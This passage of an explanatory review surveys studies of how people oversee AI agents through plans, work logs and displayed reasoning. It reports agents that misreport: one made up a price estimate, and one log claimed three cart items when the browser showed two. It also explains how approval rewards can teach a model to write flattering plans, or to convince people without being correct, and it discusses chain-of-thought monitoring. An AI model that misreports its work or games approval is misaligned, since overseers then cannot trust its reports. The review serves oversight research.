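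In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, so it missed one of them. People who could edit the plan only had to split the step, yet only about one in nine got a correct result. According to He and colleagues, the plans may have been convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request.

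Editing also spoiled some good plans. In the alarm task, the share of correct results was about 92% among people who could not edit and 78% among those who could, a significant difference. Average plan quality across all tasks fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Part of this fall came from the experiment's design, because a plan that already has the top rating can only stay the same or get worse. But the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so the figures may understate the damage editing can do.

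Control over execution helped most in the trip task. The plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and people who checked its actions could correct the choice. Neither kind of control significantly improved success across all six tasks. Control over planning made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and both kinds of control lowered people's confidence.

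The researchers counted trust in a plan as justified only if the plan had the top rating. By this measure, people were wrong to trust the credit card plan, which led to the correct result 78% of the time without their help, and right to trust the trip plan, which did so only 6% of the time. A plan's quality is therefore an imperfect guide to what the agent will do. About a third of tasks with a top-rated plan failed, mostly because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or could not produce a valid action. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who approves "kitchen first, then the hall" would still need to check where the robot goes.

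The experiment tested what people gain from being able to change a plan. All four groups had a plan to judge, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying a plan is better than displaying nothing.

### Finding errors in a record of the work

Many agents also show a record of what they have done, including their stated reasons for each step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find errors in such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

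The first study used Magentic-UI without modifying it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent made up an estimate of the child's price because it could not find the real one. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, one person believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

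The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, people's explanations suggest a problem with flowcharts. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong price from a web page.

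For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting answers that were right.

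People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. When people missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the old one (3.6). The checklist may have contributed to this false confidence, because it showed a green tick wherever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it had not been.

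A tidy format can also be more popular than it is useful. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. In one format the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, in another it divided the problem into smaller questions, and in a third it worked through the problem step by step. The researchers chose problems that the model had solved correctly in every format, then inserted a single error into some solutions so they knew where each error was.

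People preferred the plans and the smaller questions, but were better at finding errors in the plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct solutions as wrong. They also reported high trust in those formats and little willingness to check them. In the factual-knowledge problems, one of the three sets, the researchers could insert errors cleanly into only two formats, so comparisons within the arithmetic and logic problems are fairer than an overall average.

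### Judging an answer with the reasoning in view

Developers often train language models on preference labels, in which a person chooses the better of two answers. Seeing the model's reasoning might make these labels more accurate, because the person could spot a faulty step, or less accurate, if a persuasive argument leads them to choose the worse answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on a simpler judgement, whether a single answer was right or wrong. They recruited high-school graduates who could follow an explanation of a difficult science or mathematics problem but probably could not solve it themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations. The figures below for wrong answers were calculated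 from the accuracy rates in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning is persuasive without being informative, and that it significantly increases false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results this share was lower with the full reasoning (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%), because people who saw the reasoning accepted many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones. Arguments for and against were the only explanation that clearly lowered the acceptance of wrong answers in this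 sample. The best and worst groups differed in accuracy by less than seven percentage points, with about 200 judgements per group, so the difference could be due to chance.

*Arguments that Alter Minds*, a 2025 paper, reports that arguments written by language models shifted people's ratings of how plausible an answer was, upwards or downwards depending on the side argued. The researchers had chosen the model whose arguments people found most convincing, so other models' arguments might not have the same effect.

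None of these experiments collected preference labels, so they do not show whether labels improve when the person sees the reasoning. Palod and colleagues' results suggest testing a design that shows the person the case both for and against each answer.

### When the display earns the reward

A supervisor who approves a bad plan spoils one task. If the approval also serves as a reward, the model becomes more likely to write similar plans.

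Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot fit behind the sofa uses a language model to write its plans. Half the time it writes "clean the living room except behind the sofa", and half the time it writes "clean the whole living room", but it cleans the same area either way. The owner prefers the second plan and presses +1 when it appears. Under COACH, this makes the robot more likely to write the second plan next time. The floor is no cleaner, and the owner is less likely to learn about the dust behind the sofa. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the +1 rewarded the plan's wording.

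In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval could make it better at convincing people that its answers were right without making the answers right more often. The same year, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for correct mathematical solutions that a weaker model could verify, and people then found the solutions easier to check. Wen's model could earn its reward by convincing someone that a wrong answer was right, whereas Kirchner's model also had to answer correctly.

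Rewarding a stated intention is safer if the learner cannot control how it states it. The robot Nexi always announced the action it had chosen, so punishment could change its choice but could not teach it to announce a different action from the one it chose. Legible motion offers less protection, since reward can change the shape of a path as well as its destination. A written plan offers the least, because the model can learn to change every word of it while behaving as before.

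One response is to leave the displayed reasoning out of the reward. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that if training does not directly supervise this text, it may reveal things the model is rewarded for hiding in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that the automated graders that score its models' work during training are not shown the chain of thought. Developers can then check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, did not appear to make this much harder.

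This separation can fail by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it either, because rewards for the final answer also change the model that writes the reasoning.

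The separation is harder to achieve with a human trainer. A plan can improve the trainer's feedback only if the trainer reads it, but a trainer who has read it may reward the machine for a good plan even if the cleaning is bad. The designer could divide the work between two people. One would read the plan and could edit it or stop the machine, and the other would reward the finished cleaning without having seen the plan. The second person's rewards would not directly encourage flattering plans, but that person would lose any help the plan could have given. The designer would also have to keep the first person's approvals out of later training data, since training on them would turn them into rewards.

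Another option is to reward the machine for doing what its plan stated. This would discourage the promise to clean behind the sofa, but the machine could also earn the reward by writing plans so vague that almost any behaviour would match. A plan to "clean some of the house", for example, would not help the owner decide where to intervene.
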